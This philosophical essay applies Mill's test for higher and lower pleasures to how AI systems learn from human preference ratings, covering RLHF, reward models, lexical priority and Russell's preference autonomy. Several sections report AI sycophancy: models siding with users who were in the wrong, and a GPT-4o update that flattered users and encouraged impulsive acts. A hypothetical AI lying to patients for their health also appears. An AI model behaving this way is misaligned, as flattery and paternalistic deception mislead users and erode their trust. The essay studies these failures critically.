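# Mill's higher and lower pleasures and the weighting of human preferences in AI

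## Mill's test for better pleasures, and how AI learns from preferences

Qualitative hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself, and that pleasures differ in value by kind as well as by amount. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the view its best-known form in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that the pleasures of thought, feeling and imagination are better than those of the body, and not only because they last longer or cost less. He thought the people to ask which kind is better are those who know both.

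Mill's passage on higher and lower pleasures runs to a few paragraphs, and philosophers have argued over it since he wrote it. It now also bears on how companies train AI systems, which they do partly with records of what people prefer. Someone sees two answers from a chatbot and picks one, and the choice goes into the training data. Each choice ordinarily counts the same. If Mill was right that some pleasures are better than others, perhaps some of those choices should count for more. But Mill was writing about pleasures, not data, so anyone who applies his test to AI has to work out what it would mean there.

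### Bentham's measure and the swine objection

Mill was defending utilitarianism, the doctrine that actions are right to the extent that they promote happiness. He took it from Jeremy Bentham, who set out in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) how a lawmaker should measure a pleasure or pain. For one person, the value of a single pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, its duration, its certainty and how soon it will come. Judging an act adds two more factors: fecundity, the chance that sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. The seventh factor is extent, the number of people affected. The lawmaker adds up the pleasures the act would bring one person, subtracts the pains, does the same for everyone else affected, and totals the results. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this calculation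 before every moral judgment, only to keep it in mind.

The list leaves out what the pleasure is taken in. Mill compressed this into a line about a children's game, push-pin, that people still quote as Bentham's: "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry". Gibbs (1986) points out in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* that this is a misquotation. Bentham wrote that, prejudice apart, push-pin is equal in value to music and poetry, and is worth more than either if it gives more pleasure. He was thinking of extent, since everybody can play push-pin but only a few people relish poetry.

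Critics thought a doctrine like this was fit for pigs. Opponents of Epicurus had used the same insult, and Mill's contemporaries had revived it. Commentators often take Mill's target to be the essayist Thomas Carlyle, who had ridiculed "pig philosophy", but Saunders notes in *Recent Critics of Mill’s Qualitative Hedonism* that Mill names no particular objector at this point.

### The competent judges

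Mill answers on the Epicureans' behalf that the critics are the ones who degrade human nature, since their comparison only works if people are capable of no pleasures beyond a pig's. He grants that earlier utilitarians also had a sound answer, which was that mental pleasures last longer, are safer and cost less. But that answer makes poetry superior only because of its circumstances, and Mill thinks a utilitarian can say that poetry is better in itself.

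Mill's test has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not out of moral obligation. In the stronger form, the preferred pleasure is a higher one, so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters, if they prefer it even though they know it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other that their nature is capable of. Scholars dispute whether Mill thought that no amount of a lower pleasure could ever make up for the loss of a higher one. Gibbs found a draft of the argument in Mill's diary for March 1854, and a similar, much older argument in Plato's *Republic*, where the wise are the authorities on pleasure because only they have tried every sort.

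The clause about discontent is the most important part of the test, because a preference for the more comfortable of two lives could simply be a preference for more pleasure. When someone knowingly keeps the less comfortable life, Mill reasons, something else about that life must explain the choice. He says no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if sure that the fool is better satisfied. He therefore holds that "it is better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied". He attributes this refusal mainly to a sense of dignity. He also denies that it makes the person less happy, because happiness and contentment are different, and a creature with small capacities is easy to content.

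Mill calls the people whose preference decides which pleasure is better the competent judges. They must be equally acquainted with both pleasures and equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both. The pig and the fool don't qualify because they know only their own side of the question. Someone who has sat through several operas without enjoying any of them is acquainted with opera but fails the second condition, as does a scholar who has never much enjoyed a meal. Later in the chapter, Mill adds that the judges should have habits of self-observation.

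When competent judges disagree, Mill takes the majority's verdict as final. He defends settling value by a vote by arguing that we have no better method even for quantity, since we can learn which of two pains is sharper only by asking people who have felt both.

An obvious objection is that many people who know poetry still choose drink. Mill replies that some of them give in to temptation and take the nearer good though they know it is the lesser, just as people ruin their health through bodily indulgence though they know health is worth more. Others start out with youthful enthusiasm and slide into indolence and selfishness over the years. Mill does not believe that this second group ever chose the lower pleasures over the higher. The capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", and in most young people it dies when their work and company give it no exercise. By the time they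 devote themselves to lower pleasures, they are no longer competent judges, because those are the only pleasures they can reach or still enjoy.

This is plausible psychology, but it is also suspiciously convenient. Mill can attribute some contrary choices to weakness and the rest to lost capacity, so a judge who calmly prefers the lower pleasure will be hard to find whatever the facts are. To avoid that, he would need some sign of lost capacity other than the person's choices, and he does not supply one. Mill also links the higher pleasures to the higher faculties, but Gibbs observes that push-pin takes wit and skill that only humans have, and that only rational beings can gloat over another's misfortune. A pleasure can therefore draw on the higher faculties without being worth much, so Mill has to rely on the judges' preferences to distinguish higher pleasures from lower ones.

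### The charge of inconsistency

Mill's early critics mostly objected that he could not rank pleasures by quality and remain a hedonist. Henry Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that we call pleasures by that name because they share one property, pleasantness. If pleasure is all we are after, the reasonable choice is always the more pleasant one. When we call mutual affection a better pleasure than a good dinner, we often just mean that it is more pleasant. We might mean instead that it is nobler though less pleasant, but then our reason for preferring it is no longer a hedonist's reason. So either a difference in quality is really a difference in quantity, or pleasure is not the only good.

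F. H. Bradley similarly objected that grading pleasures by quality does not fit with a principle of seeking the greatest amount. G. E. Moore compared pleasure to colour, arguing that if colour were the only possible end, there could be no reason to prefer red to blue unless red were somehow more of a colour. Mill left himself more open to such objections in his fourth chapter by claiming that people can desire a thing only in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant. Gibbs reports that D. D. Raphael used this claim to argue that Mill's judges are in fact reporting on quantity, since to prefer something is to desire it more strongly, which for Mill means finding it more pleasant.

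The best reply is that the critics assume the point at issue. Intensity and duration are features of a pleasure itself rather than of its causes or effects, but Fletcher (2008), in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, asks why they should be the only such features that affect its value. A pleasure's quality may be just as much a feature of it. Moore's comparison works only if all pleasures are one uniform feeling that varies in strength and length. Bentham held that view, but Mill rejects it when he says that pleasures are not homogeneous. A hedonist who agrees with Mill can say that the higher pleasures are better without saying that they contain more pleasure.

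Saunders gives the example of someone who cares only about wine and chooses 125 ml of one wine over 250 ml of another. The choice does not show that they care about something other than wine. Fletcher adds that Moore could have defended Mill using Moore's own idea that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. A pleasure worth 5, together with the use of a higher faculty worth nothing by itself, might make a whole worth 10. Gibbs replies to Raphael that pleasures can be more or less valuable without value being an amount in the way that duration is.

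All this only clears Mill of contradiction. Fletcher allows that qualitative hedonism may be consistent but still unmotivated and false. A wine drinker can usually say something about what makes a wine good, whereas Mill offers a way to find out which pleasures are better but, apart from his remarks on dignity, says very little about what makes them better.

The charge matters less for AI than it did for the Victorians. Sidgwick's alternative, that nobility is a second good alongside pleasure, contradicts hedonism, but a developer does not have to be a hedonist to rank preferences by quality. The developer does need someone qualified to do the ranking.

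### From choices to scores

AI developers already collect comparisons in bulk. Preference-based alignment means making an AI system act well by having it learn and satisfy human preferences. The most familiar form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people chose in comparisons. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer. A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it cannot check which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, to take Lambert's example. People can say which poem they like more, and judging is far easier than writing a good one.

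The procedure goes like this. A model produces two answers to the same request, and an annotator, a person whose comparisons developers use in training, picks one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any output a single score. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher. What connects choices to scores is a statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

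P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds. If A leads by 1 point, the annotator will choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88%. To fit the scores, developers start with the annotators' choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 70 annotators out of 100 chose A, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85.

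That lead measures how reliably people chose A, not how much better A was for them, so a trivial advantage that everyone notices produces a bigger lead than a profound one that 70% notice. Some developers do ask how strongly annotators prefer a response. Annotators for early versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, used an eight-point scale. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" for training.

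Lambert counts Bentham's calculus among the ancestors of this method, which similarly combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number. A single score doesn't by itself conflict with Mill's view, since it would favor better answers if annotators regularly chose them over more comfortable ones. But it leaves out the reason for each choice and the standing of the person who made it.

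Preference data also records choices rather than pleasures. Mill's judges have enjoyed both pleasures and report which is more worth having, apart from any duty to prefer it. An annotator reads two texts and picks one, perhaps on a subject new to them, and often under instruction. OpenAI gave the annotators of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that a choice is not the same as a preference, and adds that preferences change over time and with the framing of the question. The recorded choice does not show whether the annotator knew both sides, or which answer would have done them more good.

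### What could be given more weight

Quality weighting means giving some preferences more influence because of what they are for or how well founded they are. If each of the 30 choices for B counts three times, B wins by 90 to 70, and A's lead of 0.85 becomes a deficit of about 0.25. Deciding what earns the extra weight is much harder than doing this arithmetic, and the phrase "better preferences" conflates several different answers. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with a geometry problem. Answer A gives the solution, and answer B leads the student through the proof.

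A developer could give some annotators' preferences more weight than others'. For example, if two annotators disagree about A and B, the one who has enjoyed both working out proofs and being spared the work could count for more than the one who knows only the second pleasure. Mill's two conditions on judges are a rule of this kind.

A developer may also have to weight one person's choices against each other, without ranking anyone above anyone else. The same student picks A at midnight and B on Saturday morning, or picks A and says the next day that B would have been better. The developer has to decide which of the student's choices to go by. Mill's remarks about temptation apply directly, since he thought people often choose the nearer good even when they know it is less valuable.

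The weight could also attach to kinds of satisfaction. For everyone, understanding a proof would then count for more than relief at finishing the homework, even for a student who steadily and calmly prefers the relief. This option is closest to what Mill wrote, because he ranks pleasures, but the training data supports it least. A log of comparisons can include who made each choice and when, so a developer could weight the choices by person or occasion. The log doesn't include the kind of satisfaction at stake, so somebody would have to add it.

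## The case for giving better preferences more weight

A student may pick the finished solution at midnight and say the next day that the proof would have been better. People usually rate an answer when they get it, so the midnight choice goes into the training data and the second thought does not. A developer who counts every recorded choice equally gives the first a weight of one and the second a weight of zero. The strongest argument for quality weighting is that equal counting is not neutral, because the developer, by choosing when to ask, has already favored the student's hasty wants over the considered ones.

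The argument matters mainly when people want something in the moment that they would not want on reflection. People often seem to want flattery in this way.

### Flattery gets good ratings

Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it agrees with its users or praises them more than it should. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how common this is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but eleven AI models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

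The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In the first, people read about a quarrel and saw either a reply that took the user's side or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. People who got sycophantic answers were also more convinced that they had been right. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise mend things was 28% lower than the other group's in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second.

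A developer who trained a reward model on those ratings would be rewarding flattery. But the experiments measured what people intended right after the exchange, so they don't show how many would have rated the answers lower a week later.

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, and this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

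Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of ordinary users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on live users, and they seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' preference and launched the update. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout, and later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

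One vague hunch is not much evidence that those few testers were competent judges in Mill's sense, although they had long experience and noticed what the crowd had missed. To know how far to trust such hunches, we would need to know how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

### Mistaken choices and lower pleasures

The GPT-4o case is good evidence that a developer should not take raw ratings at face value. It is much weaker evidence for ranking pleasures by kind, because the users who liked the update may have been mistaken. Much of the pleasure of hearing that your business plan is brilliant depends on believing that the praise is honest, so many people would stop enjoying it if they learned that the chatbot praises nearly every plan. A developer can discount these users' ratings because they lacked a relevant fact, without ranking pleasures as higher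 or lower. This follows the economist John Harsanyi's idea of informed preferences.

The two explanations differ in the case of a user who has made no mistake. She knows that the chatbot praises everyone, has benefited from frank criticism too, and still wants the praise after thinking it over calmly. Someone who only wants to correct mistakes has no reason to discount her preference, while someone who ranks pleasures by kind may still do so. OpenAI's account does not cover users like her.

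OpenAI's remedy also fits the first explanation better. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. That gives a user's later verdict more influence than their earlier one, but both verdicts come from the same user.

The experiments on quarrels point to a further harm, since someone who won't apologize leaves a friend or partner worse off. But Bentham's calculus already counts the harm to everyone affected, without ranking pleasures by quality.

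Mill's point that capacities die from disuse strengthens the case, because long-term satisfaction is a poor guide if the product changes the person. After a year of daily flattery, someone might report being very satisfied but might no longer be able to enjoy criticism at all. Asking for the rating later would make it less reliable, and the user would have no false belief to correct. This is the best argument from sycophancy for a ranking by kind. So far it rests on a guess about what happens over a year, since Cheng and colleagues showed only that people wanted to return after a brief exchange.

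### A fixed floor, and values that don't fit on one scale

Some researchers would rather stop treating people's combined preferences as the target. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train AI to meet fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let people's differing values decide only what those standards leave open. They start from the same gap between what people want on reflection and what they choose in the moment, since people say they want an AI to be accurate and honest but then reward it for agreeing with them.

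Kazeev and Phan want developers to check each part of the floor against something other than approval. Developers can test accuracy with forecasting scores and competence by results, such as whether a business plan produces a business. They can test honesty by checking whether the confidence a model expresses matches the probabilities it has computed internally.

Of the four parts, competence is the objective, which the AI should pursue as far as it can, and the other three are constraints on how it may do so. Kazeev and Phan explain the difference with a medical example. Patients stick to a treatment better when they have inflated confidence in it, so an AI rewarded only for patients' health would learn to lie to them for their own good. If honesty were just one more term in the total, a large enough gain in health would justify the lie, whereas a constraint rules it out whatever the gain.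 They allow some compromise over how strictly to enforce the honesty constraint. For example, a model may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not make up a customer's testimonial.

The floor gives some preferences no weight, such as a wish for help with a bribe. It would also stop the AI from telling the well-informed user who wants praise that her bad plan was good, but only because the praise would be false, not because enjoying it is a lower pleasure. The floor requires the geometry student's solution and proof to be correct, but doesn't settle which of them the student should get. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as competent help. They treat disagreement about the goal, such as whether to judge an education by later earnings or by autonomy, as a legitimate difference in values.

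They accept that their floor comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each part of it can be measured against an outside benchmark, while values such as gender roles cannot. That makes the floor easier to check, but it doesn't show that the things we can check matter most. A defender of higher pleasures would say that some of the most important goods have no benchmark.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object instead to the assumption that a single score can represent everything people value. In their example, someone can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not think that either option is better or that the two are equally good. One way to test for equality is to add a small sum of money to one option. If the two were equal, the money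 would decide the choice, but many people would still be unable to choose.

No single score can behave like that. Two numbers are either equal or unequal, and any increase to one of two equal numbers makes it the larger. So a reward model will always produce a ranking or an exact tie, even when people neither rank the options nor consider them equal. Tan and colleagues suggest representing a choice in steps instead. The person judges the options by each value separately, combines those judgments where they can, leaves gaps where they can't, and then decides. They would align AI assistants with standards suited to the assistant's role, negotiated by everyone with a stake, instead of with the user's preferences.

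Neither paper ranks pleasures as Mill does. Kazeev and Phan set some requirements that preferences cannot override, and Tan and colleagues doubt that a person's values always yield a ranking. Anyone who wants to use Mill's distinction in training has to rank pleasures and say how much more a higher one counts.

### Chocolate, sex and reading

The most extreme answer is lexical priority, a ranking in which no amount of the lower good can make up for any loss of the higher. In *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, Saunders compares it to a football league table, where goal difference only separates teams that are level on points.

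Mill says the judges would not give up the higher pleasure for any quantity of the lower one that their "nature is capable of", and the philosopher Jonathan Riley takes this to mean any finite amount. Mill's 1854 diary lends this reading some support, since he wrote there that "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower" and put no limit on how much more.

Saunders replies that Mill makes only a conditional claim, that if judges would refuse any quantity of the lower pleasure, then the other is far superior in quality. Mill does not say that judges would refuse any quantity whenever two pleasures differ in quality, and elsewhere he talks of measuring quality against quantity. Saunders gives the example of Edmund Gettier, a philosopher who published one famous paper in 1963 and nothing else of note. A hiring committee might reasonably prefer someone with many slightly weaker papers,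 but it would not prefer someone with a thousand papers at the level of an average undergraduate. Greater quantity can therefore make up for a small difference in quality, but may not make up for a large one.

Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, is closer to Riley, but argues that the sentence in *Utilitarianism* cannot establish lexical priority by itself. A judge's nature is capable of at most a lifetime of the lower pleasure, so the judge's refusal is not evidence about a million lifetimes of it, although Mill's other writings might be. This hardly matters for one person's choices, but it matters a good deal to a company with hundreds of millions of users, which might have to weigh a little higher pleasure for one of them against a lot of lower pleasure for all the rest.

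A simpler objection to the lexical reading is that people don't choose that way. Kristin Schaupp points out that few of us would give up chocolate for any amount of reading, and Michael Hauskeller says the same about giving up sex for opera. If the judges won't make these trades, the supposedly higher pleasures do not have lexical priority by Mill's own test.

Saunders agrees that it would be absurd to give up chocolate for books, but denies that Mill has to recommend it. After several hours of poetry, the next hour brings less pleasure, and cake may bring so much more that it is the better choice despite its lower quality. People who refuse to give up chocolate may also want some of each. A fair test would compare an amount of one pleasure with an amount of the other, without asking anyone to give up either for life. Sex may count as a higher pleasure too, because Mill never defines higher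 pleasures as mental ones, and sex within a long and loving relationship may well engage the higher faculties. If competent judges rank it above opera, it is the higher of the two.

These are good replies, but the point about variety also weakens Mill's own evidence. An intelligent person would lose a whole range of pleasures by becoming a fool, so refusing to become one could be a preference for variety too. Saunders accepts that Mill was careless in moving from comparing pleasures to comparing whole lives.

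Beaumont thinks Mill meant to compare whole lives. On this view, Mill's ranking applies to the enjoyment of a way of living, such as one that includes the ability to read. Choosing cake over a book this evening is a choice within that way of living, and may only reflect a taste for variety. This reading makes a very strong priority for higher pleasures easier to believe, but developers would have little use for that priority, because a single chatbot answer almost never moves anyone from one way of living to another, though thousands of answers might. Beaumont notes that someone who always chose dessert over reading could lose the capacities that the better life depends on.

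### What lexical priority does under risk

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the strength of the weighting. Suppose an outcome contains H whole units of higher good and L units of lower good. The units are imaginary, since nobody knows how to measure either kind of good.

A developer could score outcomes as 10H + L, where H and L are the numbers of higher and lower units. Eleven lower units would then outscore one higher unit, 11 to 10. Under lexical priority, the developer compares H first and uses L only to break ties, so one higher unit outweighs any number of lower units.

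An AI choosing between answers has only probabilities to go on, not the certain outcomes assumed so far. The usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The natural way to extend lexical priority is to do this for the higher good first and use the lower good only to break ties. A one-in-a-billion chance of one higher unit then counts as 0.000000001 higher units, which is more than zero and so outranks any certain amount of lower good. A tutor that followed this rule would refuse the tired student the solution if the proof had even a slightly better chance of awakening a love of mathematics. Almost any two answers will differ slightly in some such chance, so ties would hardly ever occur, and comfort and relief would in practice count for nothing.

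Lexical priority goes wrong here because it breaks one of the four axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if maximizing the average value of a single score. Tan and colleagues list the axioms as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Lexical priority breaks only continuity, which requires that if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, there is some chance of X, with Z otherwise, that you find exactly as good as Y for certain.

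Let X be one higher unit, Y one lower unit and Z nothing. Under 10H + L, a gamble with a 10% chance of X and a 90% chance of Z is exactly as good as Y, since both score 1. Under lexical priority, no probability of X makes the gamble exactly as good as Y. Any probability above zero, however small, makes it better than Y, and a probability of zero leaves only Z, which is worse than Y.

A developer might try to keep the lexical order while using a single score, such as H + L/(1 + L), where H is the number of whole units of higher good and L is the number of units of lower good. This works when outcomes are certain. The second term rises with every lower unit but never reaches 1, so no amount of lower good can match one more unit of higher good. Eleven lower units, for example, score about 0.92, while one higher unit scores 1. Under risk, however, lower good can outweigh a chance of higher good.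 A 10% chance of one higher unit has an expected score of 0.1, which is less than the 0.5 for one certain lower unit.

| Rule | One higher unit or 11 lower units, both certain | 10% chance of one higher unit, or one certain lower unit | Chance of one higher unit that equals one certain lower unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10H + L | 11 lower units | Equal | 10% |
| Lexical priority | One higher unit | The 10% chance | None |
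| H + L/(1 + L) | One higher unit | The lower unit | 50% |

The last rule gives the higher good less protection than it seems to. Ninety-nine lower units score 0.99, so they rank below a guaranteed higher unit but above a 98% chance of one. The formula also works only because the higher good comes in whole units. Half a unit would score 0.5 and rank below two lower units, which score about 0.67. If both goods could come in any fraction, no single score could preserve the lexical order.

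Someone could keep lexical priority by rejecting continuity. Philosophers dispute the axioms, and Tan and colleagues argue that a rational agent need not satisfy completeness. But their argument is about people who cannot rank their options, and lexical priority ranks every pair. Defenders of lexical priority would need a separate reason for letting a one-in-a-billion chance override everything else.

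A more sensible approach is to replace lexical priority with a finite rate of exchange, like the 10 in 10H + L. Neither the evidence about flattery nor ordinary comparisons show what that rate should be. If every annotator chose the proof over the solution, the proof's best-fitting lead in the Bradley–Terry model would grow without limit, but the same would happen if every annotator chose an answer without a typo over the same answer with one.

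## Russell's case for leaving the ranking to each person

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019) would let each person decide how to weigh their own higher and lower pleasures. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

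Russell's idea of a preference is much broader than a thumbs-up. If you could watch two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, your preferences would be whatever decided which life you would rather have. Everyday choices are only evidence of them. Russell thinks future machines could keep a separate model of these preferences for every person on Earth.

Leaving the ranking to people can still mean helping them pursue difficult pleasures. In one of Russell's examples, Harriet wants to climb Everest. A robot could carry her to the top, but she wants the challenge and the exultation of succeeding, so a robot that understood her preferences would check her equipment and let her climb. If the geometry student wants to work out the proof, the same reasoning favors the proof, without anyone declaring it a higher pleasure.

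### What the book says about Mill

Mill appears three times in chapter 9, "Complications: Us". Russell quotes him on sailors, who go to sea with their astronomical calculations already done, to show that a utilitarian can follow moral rules. He credits Bentham and Mill with giving everyone's preferences equal weight. He also answers the complaint that utilitarianism neglects poetry with one sentence, which says that Mill valued intellectual pleasures far above "mere sensations" and quotes the line about the dissatisfied human and the satisfied pig, but he does not propose weighting by quality. An endnote adds that Mill's version of Bentham's ideas had an extraordinary influence on liberal thought. The index lists no other mentions of Mill.

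He also mentions G. E. Moore, who wanted to maximize states of mind that are valuable in themselves, such as the contemplation of beauty. Russell rejects the whole approach, saying that utilitarian philosophers don't need to lay down what people ought to want, and AI researchers have even less reason to, since "humans can do that for themselves."

This objection is stronger against Moore than against Mill. Moore said which states of mind were worth having, whereas Mill proposed to ask people who had tried both pleasures, and they rank the pleasures for themselves. But Mill then lets the majority of these competent judges decide which pleasure is better for everyone, including the judges who disagreed, and Russell's view does not allow this.

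### Harsanyi's principle and theorem

Russell takes his view from John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy. In deciding what is good or bad for someone, Harsanyi wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". People have short-term desires that conflict with their deeper preferences, so Harsanyi went by informed preferences, meaning what a person would prefer with the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm mind. The student's choice on Saturday morning can therefore overrule the one they made at midnight, but another person's choice, such as a mathematician's, can't overrule the student's.

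Harsanyi also proved a theorem about deciding on behalf of several people. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a single score, their utility, can represent them, and suppose the decider's preferences do too. Then add one assumption, that whenever everybody is indifferent between two outcomes, the decider is also indifferent. It follows that the decider must be maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

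W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is the weight the decider gives it, and so on for all n people.

The added assumption excludes one kind of quality weighting. Suppose two students are each indifferent between an hour of geometry and an hour of cards, and a developer gives geometry a bonus because it is the higher pleasure. The machine then ranks geometry above cards although neither student does, which violates the assumption. With a large enough bonus, the machine would choose geometry even if both students preferred cards.

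Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, so it allows some people to count more than others. He argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an impersonal decider should use them. Anyone who wants competent judges to count triple can therefore accept the theorem, but has to answer his argument about impersonality.

Equal weights also require a common scale. Russell describes a person, Alice, who might value a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1, or at +1,000 and −1,000. Either way she will give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so her choices don't show which scale is hers. The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow concluded that comparing utilities between people was impossible. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that even if it were possible, a "utility monster" who felt everything far more intensely than ordinary people do could claim nearly all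 the resources.

An opera lover could similarly claim that one evening of opera is worth a thousand of other people's dinners. Russell suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors. He suggests comparing them through something everyone has, such as time, by asking how many minutes of waiting at an airport a lollipop is worth. If he is right, the opera lover's figure is probably much too high.

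### Alice, Bob and the rain

Harsanyi's theorem also depends on everyone starting with the same beliefs. According to a result Russell published with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai in 2018, when people start with different beliefs, the weights have to change over time, giving more weight to the people whose beliefs turn out to fit the facts.

Russell's example is a robot looking after two children. Alice wants to go to the movies and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. The robot can please them both by promising the movies if it rains and the beach if it doesn't.

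Russell gives no numbers, so suppose that Alice puts the chance of rain at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.1. Each child gets a utility of 1 from the outing they want and 0 from the other. A coin toss would give each child an expected utility of 0.5. The robot's promise gives each child 0.9 by their own forecast, so both prefer it.

To keep the promise, the robot in effect changes the children's weights. They start at 0.5 each. When it rains, the robot multiplies each weight by the probability that child gave to rain:

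Alice: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
Bob: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

Alice now counts nine times as much as Bob, so they go to the movies. If it had been sunny, Bob would have counted nine times as much as Alice. If they made the same forecasts for the next day and it rained again, Alice's advantage would grow to 81 to 1.

The calculation sets the weights using only the children's forecasts, not what they want. If Alice had expected rain but longed to go to the beach, the rain would still have raised her weight to nine times Bob's. This resembles Mill's view in that experience has given one person's preferences more weight than another's, but the rain is not evidence that movies are better than beaches.

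The children could make forecasts about pleasure instead. If Alice predicts that Bob will enjoy the opera, Bob predicts that he won't, and he does enjoy it, Alice gains weight. She would have gained just as much by correctly predicting that he would be bored, so even here the rule rewards accurate belief, not better taste.

### Malice and envy

Russell makes an exception for people who want to hurt others. In his simplest model, Alice's utility is a + Cb, where a is her own well-being, b is Bob's, and C measures how much she cares about Bob. If C is negative, she is happier when Bob suffers. Harsanyi would exclude from the total any preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Russell thinks designers can reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" in such cases.

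This is a form of quality weighting, since a preference loses influence because of what it is for. But Russell's reason for discounting Alice's preference is the harm to Bob, not the poor quality of her pleasure. He would be ready to discount gloating even though it requires higher faculties, as Gibbs observed, but his exception doesn't cover drinking alone, which requires very little of them.

Envy and pride are harder to remove. Suppose Alice also minds being worse off than Bob and enjoys being better off, with a combined strength of K. Her utility becomes:

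a + Cb + K(a − b) = (1 + K)a + (C − K)b

If C is 0.54 and K is 0.4, this comes to 1.4a + 0.14b. If Alice instead cares much less about Bob, with C at 0.1, but feels no envy or pride, her utility is a + 0.1b. Both utilities weight a and b in the same proportion, so the two Alices would make the same choices, and a machine that observed only those choices could not tell which of them had envy to discount.

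Russell recognizes this difficulty, and also worries that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem. He notes that people value many things, including an education and an accent, partly because others don't have them. A box at the opera could easily be another example, in which case a developer who discounted pride would also have to discount some of the demand for the higher pleasures.

### Mistakes and durian

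When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he made at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. Russell says a machine should conclude that he wanted to win but couldn't work out the right move, not that he wanted to lose. Similarly, a parent who slaps a child in anger may regret it at once, and the slap is usually evidence of poor self-control, not cruelty. Mill thought the same about people who give in to temptation. But for Russell, a choice is a mistake only if it goes against what the person wants more deeply, whatever better judges might want.

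Mill was too ready to explain away choices he didn't like, and a machine could do the same. Russell describes a robot that is certain Harriet values a paperclip at 25 cents or more and a staple at 75 cents or less. It offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. Under the robot's assumptions, her refusal must be a mistake, and the mistake is smallest if she values a paperclip at exactly 25 cents. As she keeps refusing, the robot becomes certain of that figure. It can't conclude that paperclips are worth less to her, because it ruled that out at the start.

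A machine that was certain nobody could really prefer cards to poetry would count every hour spent on cards as a mistake. Russell suggests starting with an estimate that gives every possible rate of exchange between the two some chance of being right. This removes the certainty, but the machine still needs a good account of how people make mistakes.

People can also be wrong about whether they would like things they have never tried. Some people think durian tastes better than any other fruit, and others compare it to sewage. Russell avoided tasting it before the book came out so that he could use himself as an example of someone who didn't know whether he would like it. Harriet may be convinced that she hates durian, then find some in a fruit salad and love it. A tactful robot could warn her when a preference rests on prejudice or fear of the unknown.

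This brings back half of Mill's test, since Russell treats a preference grounded in experience as better evidence than a guess. But he doesn't share Mill's other condition, that a judge must be able to enjoy both pleasures. If Harriet's genes made durian disgusting to her, Mill would have to disqualify her as a judge of it, whereas Russell would simply treat her as someone who doesn't like it. A machine might use other people's enjoyment to help predict hers, but not to overrule her.

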